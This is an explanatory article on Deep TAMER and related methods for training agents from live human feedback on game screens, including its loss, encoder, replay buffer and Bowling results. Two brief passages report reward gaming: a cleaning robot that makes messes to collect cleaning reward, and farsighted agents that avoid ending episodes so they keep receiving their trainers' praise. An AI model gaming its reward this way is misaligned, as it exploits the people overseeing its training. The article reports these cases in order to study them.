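# Learning from live human reward with image inputs in Deep TAMER, Deep COACH and DQN-TAMER

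## What is live human reward, and why are images hard for it?

Live human reward is a way of training a computer program in which a person, the trainer, watches the program act and signals approval or disapproval while it is still acting. Each feedback signal is usually a press of a "good" or "bad" button, which counts as +1 or −1. Trainers do not need to know how to program or how to do the task themselves, as long as they can tell good behaviour from bad. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, took the idea from animal training, in which a trainer shapes behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations of the target.

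Early experiments with live human reward used tasks that a short list of numbers could describe. Deep TAMER (2017), DQN-TAMER (2018) and Deep COACH (2019) combined live human reward with deep neural networks, many-layered models that can take raw images as input. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH learned from screen images in 10 to 15 minutes of training. The original DQN-TAMER experiments used grid coordinates and similarly small inputs, so they did not test whether the method works with images.

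Chatbot developers also train with human judgements, but the people judge finished outputs. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the standard procedure, in which people compare outputs in pairs and a model fitted to their choices supplies the reward. With live human reward, the program keeps acting while the trainer decides, so every judgement arrives a little late.

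### A bowling game, with and without a score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) tested its method on the Atari video game Bowling, whose screen shows a small figure at one end of a lane and the pins at the other. The agent receives the current picture about 20 times a second and each time picks one of four actions: up, down, bowl or nothing. Up and down move the figure until it releases the ball, after which one press of either key puts a spin on the ball. Each cycle of observing, picking and executing is a time step, and what the agent observes is its state. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. A policy that lines the figure up before bowling is better than one that bowls from wherever the figure stands.

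Normally the game itself supplies the reward, a number that a programmer has tied to events in the game. In Bowling it is the points for fallen pins, up to 270 over ten frames. The agent's goal is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows time step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 makes the agent farsighted, while an agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next reward and is usually called myopic, as in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021).

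In Bowling, points arrive only when the ball reaches the pins. If the ball rolls for three seconds, the score comes sixty time steps after the release, and it doesn't show whether the position, the release or the spin earned the points. Working out which earlier actions a reward is for is called the credit assignment problem. Many tasks also have no built-in score, and a badly designed one can encourage the wrong behavior. Poole and Lee give the example of a cleaning robot that dirties a room on purpose to collect more reward for cleaning it.

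Knox and Stone hid the programmed reward from the agent. In their setup, a trainer who knows what counts as doing well watches the agent on a screen and presses one of two keys, and the agent learns only from those key presses. Knox and Stone preferred this to teaching by demonstration or advice. Demonstration requires someone who can perform the task, which is hard when the task is flying a helicopter. Advice requires a language that the program can interpret, and a trainer may see that a move went badly without being able to explain why.

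### The original TAMER method

Knox and Stone (2008) first presented TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) with an agent that played Tetris, and the 2009 paper described it more fully.

The method assumes that trainers already consider future consequences when they give feedback. A trainer who sees the bowling figure walk past the middle of the lane can press "bad" straight away, because she knows roughly where a ball from there will end up. Knox and Stone concluded that the agent does not need to work out distant consequences itself. It can treat each signal as a label on what it has just done and learn to predict the labels, which is supervised learning.

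Suppose that $H(s,a)$ is the feedback the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns an estimate of it, the predicted-feedback function $\hat{H}(s,a)$. In the 2009 experiments this estimate was linear. A programmer describes each combination of state and action by a list of numbers, its features $f(s,a)$, and the model multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results:

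$$\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$$

All the weights $w$ start at zero. At every time step, the agent computes $\hat{H}$ for each available action and takes the action with the highest value, without considering what might follow. It is enough for $\hat{H}$ to rank the actions in the same order as $H$, even if it gets the size of the trainer's feedback wrong.

Knox and Stone found that the trainer's feedback can lead an agent to try new actions even if it always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Each "bad" lowers the prediction for the action the agent took, until another action's prediction is higher and the agent tries that one. If the trainer does not know of a good action or cannot judge it, the agent needs some deliberate experimentation.

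If the trainer has given no signal since the last time step, the algorithm does not update the weights. Silence may mean that she looked away, or that she is satisfied and has stopped giving feedback.

When a signal does come in, the agent has to decide what it refers to. In a game with 20 time steps a second, a press that comes half a second late lands ten time steps after the action that provoked it. Knox and Stone dealt with this by assuming a probability distribution $f_{\text{delay}}$ over human reaction delays, with no probability on delays under 0.2 seconds, since they took it that nobody responds faster than that. Number the recent time steps backwards from the signal, so that step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. Its credit is the probability that the trainer meant that step:

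$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f_{\text{delay}}(x)\,dx$$

The credits of all the candidate steps add up to 1. The formula assumes that each signal targets exactly one time step. Knox and Stone acknowledged that this is sometimes false, but expected little harm because the credit spreads over neighbouring steps.

With the credits in hand, the loss for one signal $h$, the quantity that learning tries to make small, is

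$$\ell = \frac{1}{2}\Big(h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat{H}(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2$$

The sum runs over the window of recent time steps, and the square applies to the whole bracket. Knox and Stone did not print the loss, but their 2009 pseudocode computes the error $h - w\cdot\sum_i c_i f(s_i,a_i)$ and then changes the weights by a step size times that error times $\sum_i c_i f(s_i,a_i)$, which is a gradient descent step on the loss above. Warnell and colleagues put the square on $\hat{H}$ inside the sum, which does not match the 2009 algorithm and looks like a misprint. Poole and Lee also write the error as the signal minus the credit-weighted sum of predictions.

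In Mountain Car, one of the 2009 tasks, a time step lasted about 0.15 seconds, and the assumed delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The step still under way when the trainer pressed the key gets no credit. The step before it overlaps the delay range for 0.1 of the 0.4 seconds and gets a credit of 0.25. The two steps before that get 0.375 each. If the trainer pressed "good", worth +1, and the model predicts 0.2 for all three credited steps, the credited sum is 0.2, the error is 0.8 and the loss is 0.32. The update then raises the predictions for those steps. Predictions of 1, 1 and 1 would bring the loss to zero, but so would 4, 0 and 0, with all the praise on the most recent of the three, because only the sum has to match. The model has to learn which predictions are right from later signals that include the same actions alongside different ones.

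Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they asked for a learner that can keep adjusting as those standards change. A stronger rival interpretation is that trainers judge each action relative to the agent's current policy, so a mediocre action can earn praise early and criticism later. COACH, the algorithm Deep COACH is based on, is built on this interpretation, which Bahrpeyma traces to 2017 work by MacGlashan and colleagues.

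TAMER can safely ignore future reward only if trainers consider later consequences when they give feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) illustrates this using a simulation in a 10-by-10 grid world, with ten runs for each agent. TAMER did poorly when the feedback was plain reward, while Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did well on the same signal. Plain reward reflects only the step just taken, so an agent that ignores later steps has little to guide it.

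One remedy is to let the agent add up predicted feedback over the future, as a later variant called VI-TAMER does. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that VI-TAMER sets the discount factor close to 1, while the original TAMER is the same method with a discount factor of 0. According to Poole and Lee, the farsighted agents coped better when the layout of a grid changed, but they also began to exploit their trainers. People tend to give more praise than blame, so an agent that maximises total praise may do better by never reaching a goal that ends the episode. Making the task continue past the goal removed the problem in those tests, which covered only simple environments.

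### What TAMER achieved on small inputs

In the 2009 study, nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough speed to reach the top. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group could not program. The Tetris trainers did two practice runs, and Knox and Stone reported results from the third run.

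TAMER's Tetris agents cleared 65.89 lines per game by their third game. Of the other learning programs that Knox and Stone compared, one cleared about 5 lines per game by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games, and the rest had not begun to learn. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent would get no better. They may have been right that TAMER had a ceiling, and other methods went far beyond its score. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

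TAMER's advantage was narrower in Mountain Car, where it was compared with two versions of Sarsa, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from the programmed reward. One version was tuned for 3 episodes and the other for 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout, but they beat the 20-episode version only over the first five episodes, after which the two were level. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Knox and Stone's interpretation was that TAMER learns a good policy after very few attempts, while a well-tuned reinforcement learner ends up better after many. These comparisons measure data in games or episodes played and leave out the trainer's time, which in the Tetris experiment was about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training, judging by Knox and Stone's instructions to their subjects.

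In both tasks, a good part of the problem was solved before training began, because the agent never had to work out what it was looking at. Mountain Car's state is two numbers. For Tetris, the programmers supplied features that described the board before and after each possible placement of a piece, and TAMER learned only how much weight to give each feature.

### 51,200 numbers and a thousand signals

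A game screen comes with no such features. Warnell and colleagues gave their Bowling agent the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, because one screen alone would not show which way the ball is moving. Each state therefore contained 160 × 160 × 2 = 51,200 numbers, but a trainer gave only on the order of 1,000 feedback signals in a 15-minute session, about one for every 25 time steps.

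A linear model needs one weight per input for each action. For Bowling, which has four actions, that makes 204,800 weights to learn from about a thousand reward signals. Many weight settings would fit those signals equally well, and nearly all of them would be useless on new screens.

More signals would not fully solve the linear model's problems either. The model adds up each pixel's contribution separately, but the value of "up" in Bowling depends on the combination of where the figure stands, whether the ball has left its hand, and where the ball is now. Warnell and colleagues attributed the original TAMER's failure on Bowling screens to its linear model.

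Images are usually processed with a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, the network can recognise a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one place, and it needs far fewer weights than if it had a separate weight for every pixel for each pattern. Further layers combine the responses into larger shapes, and the final layers turn these into the output, for example one number per action.

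Training such a network means changing its weights until the loss is small. The gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one randomly drawn example or a small random sample, called a minibatch, instead of using all the data for every step. TAMER takes the same kind of step for a linear model, using one signal at a time.

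In reinforcement learning the best-known way to use a network like this is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues applied to Atari games in 2015. It builds on Q-learning. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. Q-learning moves each Q-value towards a target made of the reward just received and the best Q-value in the next state $s'$:

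$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In Bowling, releasing the ball from a good spot earns no immediate points. The agent first learns that screens with a well-aimed ball are valuable, then that the release leading to them is valuable, and then that walking to the right spot is too. It takes a great many games to learn these values backwards from the pins.

DQN computes the Q-values with a convolutional network that takes in the screen and outputs one value per action. Successive screens are nearly identical, and training on them in order tends to make learning unstable. DQN therefore stores its experience in a replay buffer, as records of state, action, reward and next state, and trains on minibatches drawn from it at random. This method, called experience replay, also lets the network learn from the same record more than once.

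If $\gamma$ is 0 and the feedback signal replaces $r$, the second part of the target disappears, leaving only the signal. Poole and Lee derive TAMER from reinforcement learning this way, ignoring the delay in feedback. A network with DQN's architecture can therefore predict feedback with little change.

TAMER gets less training data than DQN. In DQN every time step produces a training target, even when the reward is zero, because the target includes the estimated value of the next screen. TAMER's target is the trainer's signal alone, so there is no target when the trainer presses nothing. DQN also gets its experience from a simulator that can run for as long as necessary. Warnell and colleagues say good play on Atari games takes tens of millions of frames. At Bowling's 20 frames a second, a trainer would have to watch for more than eleven days without a break to see even 20 million.

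## How does Deep TAMER learn to predict a trainer's feedback from the screen?

Because feedback signals were scarce, Warnell and colleagues first trained most of the network on screens that nobody had judged, so the trainer's signals only had to set the weights of the small remaining part. They also stored every signal so that the agent could learn from it more than once. The agent chooses its actions with a predicted-feedback function $\hat{H}(s,a)$, as in the original TAMER.

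### Compressing the screen before the trainer arrives

Before the live session, a program plays Bowling in a simulator with a random policy and saves the states it passes through, each a pair of screens with 51,200 numbers in all. Warnell and colleagues used these states to train an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder $f$ is a convolutional network that turns a state into a code of 100 numbers. The decoder $g$, built as the encoder's mirror image, turns the code back into two screens. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to make the output match the input as closely as possible, by reducing

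$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\lVert s_i - g(f(s_i))\big\rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of saved states. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared pixel differences between the two images. The autoencoder needs no human labels, because the correct output for each state is the state itself.

The code is 512 times shorter than the state, so the encoder cannot pass on every pixel. Much of a Bowling screen stays the same from one moment to the next, and the decoder can store that part in its weights. The code can then represent what changes, such as where the figure stands and which pins are still up.

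After pretraining, Warnell and colleagues discarded the decoder and froze the encoder, so its 76,035 parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, stayed the same throughout the live session. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues also froze the encoder for Deep COACH. They explained that one frozen encoder can serve several tasks in the same environment, and that feedback on a new task cannot damage it. Networks that keep learning are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new updates erase abilities the network already had. Arumugam and colleagues pretrained on 10,000 images from a random policy, but Warnell and colleagues did not report how many images they used for Bowling.

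### The part that learns from the trainer

On top of the encoder sits a much smaller network, $z$, which takes in the 100-number code and outputs a prediction for each of the four actions:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) = z(f(s),a)$$

It has two layers of 16 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The second layer feeds four outputs, one for each action. Lecture slides from UT Austin (2021) show the same sizes, 100 inputs and 4 outputs. If every unit and every output has one constant, the count of what the trainer's signals have to set is:

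| Connection | Weights | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (100) to first layer (16) | 1,600 | 16 | 1,616 |
| First layer (16) to second layer (16) | 256 | 16 | 272 |
| Second layer (16) to outputs (4) | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| All | 1,920 | 36 | 1,956 |

The small network has 1,956 weights, less than a hundredth of the linear model's 204,800, and unlike that model, it can respond to combinations of features. Training the encoder live as well would bring the count to 77,991, about forty times as many. A session still has fewer feedback signals than the small network has weights, so the trainer's feedback does not determine every weight.

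When the agent learns from a signal about "up", the error passes back only through the output for "up". But the four outputs share both layers of 16 units, so the update can also change the predictions for the other three actions. This sharing helps the agent generalise from few signals, though it can also disturb what the agent has learned about the other actions.

In the published algorithm, Warnell and colleagues set $\hat{H}$ to zero at the start. If an implementer did this by setting every weight to zero, all 16 units of a layer would compute the same number and receive the same updates, so the layer could never do more than a single unit. Small random weights avoid this problem and still make the first predictions close to zero.

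### Spreading one signal over 76 time steps

Like TAMER, Deep TAMER computes the credit $w$ for each recent time step from a probability distribution over the trainer's delays. Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds is equally likely. The window is long, but their trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, and a signal usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin it was about.

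At 20 time steps a second, each step lasts 0.05 seconds. The possible delays span 3.8 seconds, so one signal covers 3.8 / 0.05 = 76 time steps, and each gets a credit of 0.05 / 3.8, or about 0.013. If the trainer presses "good" exactly 10 seconds into the session, only the steps between 6.0 and 9.8 seconds get credit. If she presses in the middle of a time step, the window overlaps 77 steps, and the first and last share one step's worth of credit.

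Warnell and colleagues gave the lower bound as 0.2 seconds when describing the method, but as 0.28 seconds when comparing this distribution with another. The difference matters little, since with 0.28 seconds the window is about 74 steps long and each step gets a credit of 0.0134 instead of 0.0132.

For each credited step, the loss is

$$\ell = w\,\big(\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big)^2$$

where $h$ is the feedback signal. If the trainer pressed "good" and the network predicted 0.2 for the action in question, the loss for that step is 0.013 × 0.8², or about 0.008. The update moves the prediction towards 1. Because the assumed delays are equally likely, every step inside the window gets the same credit. The credit therefore works as an on-off switch here, and the common factor of 0.013 only makes the update smaller, which a larger step size would offset. A distribution with a peak would favour some steps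 over others.

### Judging each action separately or the window as a whole

The original TAMER compares the signal with the credit-weighted sum of all the predictions in the window, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately. In the Mountain Car example, predictions of 4, 0 and 0 gave TAMER a loss of zero. They give Deep TAMER a total loss of 3, which falls to zero only when the predictions are 1, 1 and 1.

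The two losses are closely related. Write $\hat{H}_i$ for the prediction for step $i$ and $\bar{H} = \sum_i w_i \hat{H}_i$ for the credit-weighted sum. Since the credits in a window add up to 1, $\bar{H}$ is an average, and Deep TAMER's loss over the whole window can be rewritten as

$$\sum_i w_i\big(\hat{H}_i - h\big)^2 = \big(\bar{H} - h\big)^2 + \sum_i w_i\big(\hat{H}_i - \bar{H}\big)^2$$

The term $(\bar{H} - h)^2$ is TAMER's loss, apart from a factor of one half. The sum that follows it measures how much the predictions in the window differ from one another, so Deep TAMER also penalizes predicting different feedback for two actions in the same window.

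There is a good argument for Deep TAMER's loss. The credit $w_i$ is the probability that the trainer meant step $i$. If she meant exactly one step and the agent doesn't know which, its expected squared error is the sum of each step's squared error times the probability that she meant that step, and this is Deep TAMER's loss. TAMER instead averages the predictions first and then computes one error, so a prediction that is too high for one step can cancel one that is too low for another. Warnell and colleagues argued more briefly that their loss comes closer to the intuition that a signal applies to individual actions. They called this a hypothesis and did not test it.

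The choice matters most for actions that fell inside the window but didn't prompt the feedback. Say the trainer praises a throw because the figure released the ball from a good spot. The release takes one time step, and the other 75 include steps in which the agent did nothing while the ball rolled, and perhaps a pointless step down just before the release. Deep TAMER pushes the predictions for all of them towards +1. TAMER's loss also raises all of them at first, and it pushes in the same direction as Deep TAMER's when every prediction in the window is the same. But once the average in the window matches the signal, TAMER stops changing the predictions, so the pointless step can stay at zero if the release has a high enough prediction. With a credit of 1/76, however, the release would need a prediction of 76 to account for the praise by itself.

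Deep TAMER can only distinguish the release from the pointless step by seeing them again in other windows. Its loss is lowest when the prediction for an action in a given state is the average of all the signals whose windows included that action. If nine out of ten releases from the middle of the lane earned "good" and one earned "bad", the network should settle near 0.8. A step down that preceded good and bad throws equally often should end up near zero. If a pointless action happens to precede every good throw, the network keeps predicting praise for it and the agent keeps doing it. In Bowling, a small wobble before each throw may not affect the score.

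The windows also overlap, so with a signal every 25 time steps and a window of 76, each time step falls into about three windows. If two of those signals were "good" and one was "bad", the target for what the agent did in that step averages one third, whatever the trainer meant. When Arumugam and colleagues ran Deep TAMER in the video game Minecraft, the agent got stuck alternating between turning left and turning right, and they blamed overlapping windows.

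### Learning from each signal more than once

The agent saves each new signal in the feedback replay buffer, along with every state and action that received credit for it. It then updates the small network straight away, using only the new signal and its 76 or so actions. Warnell and colleagues wanted each press to immediately affect the agent's behaviour.

The agent also updates the network every 10 time steps, whether or not the trainer has pressed anything. For this update it draws several stored signals at random, collects all the actions that belong to them, and uses the average gradient over this minibatch. The buffer has no size limit, and the same signal can come up any number of times. In pseudocode, the whole method is:

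```
# before the live session
collect states with a random policy
train encoder f and decoder g to reproduce them
freeze f and discard g

# live session
D = empty feedback replay buffer
for each time step i:
    observe state s
    take the action a with the highest z(f(s), a)
    record s, a, and the start and end time of the step

    if the trainer has given a new signal h:
        N = all recorded steps with credit w > 0 for this signal
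        add h and N to D
        update z on N, with loss w * (z(f(s), a) - h)^2

    if i is a multiple of 10 and D is not empty:
        B = several signals drawn at random from D, with all their steps
        update z on B, with the same loss
```

A 15-minute session at 20 time steps a second has 18,000 time steps and 1,800 buffer updates. One signal every 25 time steps adds 720 immediate updates, which roughly fits the total of about 1,000 signals. Together, that makes about 2,500 updates to the network, three and a half times as many as the signals alone would trigger. Each signal labels 76 time steps, so 720 signals produce 54,720 labelled actions, but these come from only 18,000 different time steps.

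The Deep TAMER paper gives the approximate total and rate of feedback signals for a session, so Arumugam and colleagues were slightly unfair to object that Warnell and colleagues had not reported how many signals a trainer needs. The paper does not break these figures down by trainer or into praise and blame, as Arumugam and colleagues did for their own experiments.

Replay lets the network fit the existing feedback signals more closely, but it adds no information. Even the small network has enough weights to memorize many of the signals. Testing how well $\hat{H}$ predicts signals held out from training would show whether it has memorized them.

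Old signals also get replayed more than new ones. Suppose each buffer update draws eight signals, with equal chances for everything stored. A signal from the end of the first minute would then be replayed about 54 times by the end of the session, one from the halfway point about 14 times, and one from the start of the last minute once or twice. This is fine if the trainer applies the same standard throughout. But if she becomes stricter as the agent improves, as Knox and Stone suspected trainers do, the buffer keeps retraining the network on her early, lenient judgements. The immediate update trains it on her latest judgement, but only once per signal.

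The main benefit of replay is also unclear. Warnell and colleagues wrote that their buffer deals with sparse feedback, whereas DQN's buffer keeps learning stable. But *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which builds on Deep TAMER, describes the buffer as a way to stabilise learning. Both could be true, because a minibatch that mixes signals from different moments is less skewed than 76 nearly identical screens in a row.

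### What the encoder can leave out

Once the encoder is frozen, later training can't fix its mistakes. If two screens that require different actions produce the same 100 numbers, the small network makes the same four predictions for both, no matter how often the trainer corrects it.

The autoencoder may leave out small objects such as the ball, because its loss adds up the squared error over all pixels and a ball covers few of them. If the ball covers 20 of the screen's 25,600 pixels and differs from the lane by the full range of brightness, leaving it out adds 20 to the loss. Getting every pixel's brightness wrong by 3 percent of that range adds about 23. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its loss about as much by making the lane's shade of grey slightly more accurate as by drawing the ball.

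Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured how much information about the game such encoders keep. They trained encoders on screens from an agent that took random actions in 22 Atari games, then froze them, as Warnell and colleagues had done. They trained a linear classifier to predict facts about the game, such as the position of the ball, from the encoder's output. They got the true values from the game's memory and scored the classifier with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

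For Bowling, with 16 such facts, a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, scored 0.50. An untrained convolutional network with random weights scored 0.48, and always guessing the most common value scored 0.33. An encoder trained to predict the next screen scored 0.81. The best encoder, trained to tell whether parts of two screens came from consecutive moments, scored 0.96. At locating small objects, averaged over all the games, the variational autoencoder scored 0.18, the untrained network 0.19 and the best method 0.51. Anand and colleagues think the variational autoencoder probably did poorly at this because a model that tries to reproduce every pixel is penalized little for missing the few that make up a small object.

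These results do not carry over directly to Deep TAMER, because its autoencoder is not variational, its encoder sees two screens rather than one, and its small network can use patterns that a linear classifier cannot. Its Bowling agents also learned to play well, so the code must have contained enough information for that, possibly because Bowling can be played well without tracking the ball closely. Much of the ball's path depends on where the figure stands at the release, and the figure is larger than the ball. A game that depends on tracking a fast, small ball would be a harder test for this encoder.

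Random play also limits the encoder, which only learns to compress the screens in its training data. If the random policy in Bowling chose evenly among the four actions at every time step, and the game obeyed each press at once, it would bowl after four steps on average. The chance that it would wait a full second before bowling is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. The bowler would therefore rarely get far from its starting place, although a good player has to walk it into position. Convolutional filters help because they respond to the bowler's shape wherever it stands. But the 100-number code may not record its position accurately in places it rarely visited during pretraining, and Warnell and colleagues did not report checking this. In a game with many levels, a random player might never leave the first one.

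Anand and colleagues also repeated their measurements on screens from a well-trained agent. On Bowling, the variational autoencoder scored 0.51, nearly the same as before, while the untrained network scored 0.61. Both the training and test screens came from skilled play, so these results do not show how well an encoder trained on random play handles screens from skilled play, as Deep TAMER's encoder must once the agent improves.

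Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing this in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*. They pretrained a variational autoencoder on images from a random policy, then used a programmed reward to train agents to control simulated bodies, with only the codes as input. In one condition they froze the encoder after pretraining, as in Deep TAMER. In the others they kept updating it, at different intervals, on images the agent had gathered since. The agents did better the more often the encoder was updated. Even with the most frequent updates, they did worse than agents given the simulated body's true state, which Yarats and colleagues attributed to the autoencoder not being trained for the task.

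*On the use of Deep Autoencoders for Efficient Embedded Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared agents trained with a programmed reward on raw images and on codes from a pretrained encoder. After 50 episodes, the agent with the encoder had a workable policy, while the agent without it had made little noticeable progress. Given enough time, the agent on raw images generally matched or overtook the other. Deep TAMER's 15-minute session falls entirely in the early phase, where the encoder helps most, and may be too short for an agent on raw images to catch up.

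An autoencoder that reconstructs its input more accurately can be a worse starting point for learning a task. In *The Pitfall of More Powerful Autoencoders in Lidar-Based Navigation*, a 2021 paper on robots that steer by laser distance measurements, agents with a pretrained autoencoder solved the task, while an agent without one hardly learned at all. But more accurate autoencoders led to slower training and lower reward, and some of those agents temporarily lost a policy they had already learned. The agent without pretraining had three trials, and each of the others had ten. A low reconstruction error in Deep TAMER would therefore not by itself show that the encoder suits the trainer's task.

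An encoder can also be partly frozen. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) freezes the first three layers of a pretrained encoder and keeps training the last one, so that the encoder can adapt when the images change. That agent learns from a programmed reward. With live human reward, the unfrozen layer would have to learn either from the same thousand signals or from a reconstruction loss that continues during the session and needs no signals.

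### Which parts of Deep TAMER does it need?

Warnell and colleagues credited their results to the deep network and the modified learning procedure, but their experiments do not separate the effects of the two. They reported no runs without the pretrained encoder or without the replay buffer. Comparing Deep TAMER with the original TAMER does not separate them either, because the original used a linear model, the summed loss and no replay, and any of these could have contributed to its failure on Bowling screens.

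Warnell and colleagues varied only the distribution of delays. They explained that data from human trainers is hard to obtain in quantity, so they chose the number of input screens, the encoder's structure and other settings by intuition. Arumugam and colleagues' version for Minecraft kept both the encoder and the buffer, with an update every 10 time steps, and shortened the credit window to between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Its results show how the full method behaves in another game, but they don't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the buffer.

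A direct test, called an ablation, would train four versions of the agent: with both the encoder and the buffer, with only the encoder, with only the buffer, and with neither. With nine trainers per version, the number Warnell and colleagues used, that makes 36 sessions of 15 minutes, or nine hours of recorded training, plus six hours if each trainer first practises for 10 minutes. The version without the buffer would be easy to run, since it leaves out one step of the algorithm. The version without a pretrained encoder would be harder to design, because its result would depend on what replaces the encoder. A network that trains all 77,991 parameters live would probably do badly. Frozen random weights would be a more informative comparison, because an untrained network came close to the variational autoencoder in Anand and colleagues' Bowling measurements.

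## What happened when nine people trained Deep TAMER to bowl?

Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a Deep TAMER agent to play Atari Bowling. By the end, the average agent scored higher than the trainers had when they played themselves, and higher than a professional game tester. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same screens.

### How Bowling pays out its points

A game of Bowling has ten turns of up to two balls each and follows ordinary ten-pin scoring. A strike, in which the first ball knocks down all ten pins, earns 10 points plus the number of pins that the next two balls knock down. The Atari version allows no extra balls after the last turn, so a perfect game scores 270 points instead of the usual 300. The first eight strikes earn 30 points each, the ninth earns 20 and the tenth earns 10.

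The game delays the points for a strike because their number depends on later balls. According to *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), the player gets nothing when the pins fall and receives the points at the end of the next turn, together with that turn's own points. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on learning from late rewards, reports that a turn lasts more than 200 video frames, which is more than 10 seconds if those frames match the time steps in the Deep TAMER experiment. An agent that learns from the score therefore gets no immediate reward for its best throws. For this reason, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists Bowling among the Atari games that are useful for testing credit assignment.

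A Deep TAMER trainer can press "good" as soon as the pins fall, seconds after the throw but well before the game awards the points for a strike.

### What the trainers did

Each trainer first played two full games of Bowling, which taught them the game and gave Warnell and colleagues a score to compare the agents with. The trainers then practised giving feedback to an agent for 10 minutes and could ask the experimenter questions. After that, the experimenter reset the agent and the trainer started again for 15 minutes. The final agent learned only from those 15 minutes, although the trainer had given feedback under supervision for 25. Someone training an agent alone, without the practice session, might do worse.

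For comparison, five people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screens, following the same procedure.

If a turn takes at least 200 time steps, a game takes at least 2,000, so a session of 18,000 time steps fits at most nine games. The agent would have finished about four of them after 7 minutes, so each trainer's learning curve is based on only a few final scores.

### The scores

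The Deep TAMER agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after about 7 minutes. By the end of the 15-minute session, it had also passed the professional tester's average, which Mnih and colleagues had published with their DQN results. Two deep reinforcement-learning programs that learned from the game's points made no useful progress in the same time.

Warnell and colleagues plotted these results as curves without giving the scores, so any figures are approximate. Xiao and colleagues put Deep TAMER's average at about 180 and its best score at about 200, probably by reading them off the curves. They also reported that their own method averaged 187 points, 21.4 percent more than the professional, so the professional scored about 154.

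An agent could score about 180 without a single strike. If it knocked down nine pins with every first ball and the last pin with every second ball, each of the first nine turns would earn 10 points plus the nine pins of the next ball, and the last turn would earn 10, for a total of 9 × 19 + 10 = 181. An average of 180 is therefore competent, steady bowling, at about two thirds of the maximum. Warnell and colleagues called the method a promising way to create agents with superhuman performance, but the human baseline was a single tester who averaged a little over half the maximum.

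Six of the nine agents played better than the people who trained them, and the other three roughly matched their trainers. The trainers played only two games each, without much practice, and would probably have improved with more, so the agents were compared with beginners. The result still shows that people can train an agent to do something better than they can themselves. This is harder to achieve by demonstration, because an agent that copies its teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes.

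The individual curves went up and down a lot. Warnell and colleagues suspected that stochastic gradient descent was the cause, since any single update can spoil a good throw. The scoring rules probably add to the noise. A player who misses every pin in one of the middle turns of an otherwise perfect game loses 60 points: 30 for that turn, 20 from the strike before it and 10 from the strike before that. An agent's score at the end of its session may therefore reflect its last game as much as its policy. Warnell and colleagues did not report freezing the trained agents and testing them over further games, which would have separated the two.

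The original TAMER failed to learn a useful policy in 15 minutes. Deep TAMER differs from it in several ways, so this failure does not show which part of Deep TAMER mattered. A closer comparison would give the original TAMER the encoder's 100-number code instead of the pixels. With four actions, its linear model would have 400 weights to learn instead of 204,800. If it bowled well, the encoder would account for most of Deep TAMER's advantage. If it failed again, the difference would have to come from the small network's ability to combine features, the new loss or the replay buffer.

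### When does a trainer press the button?

Deep TAMER's uniform delay distribution, from 0.2 to 4 seconds, allows for much longer delays than a person's reaction time alone would produce. In 2009 Knox and Stone gave a narrower distribution as an example, a gamma distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then tails off:

$$f_{\text{delay}}(x) = \frac{x}{0.28^2}\,e^{-x/0.28}$$

Here $x$ is the delay in seconds. The distribution peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds. Knox and Stone supported their assumptions about delay with a psychological study of how quickly people respond in visual search tasks. The gamma distribution is a reasonable guess for a trainer who reacts to each thing the agent does as she sees it.

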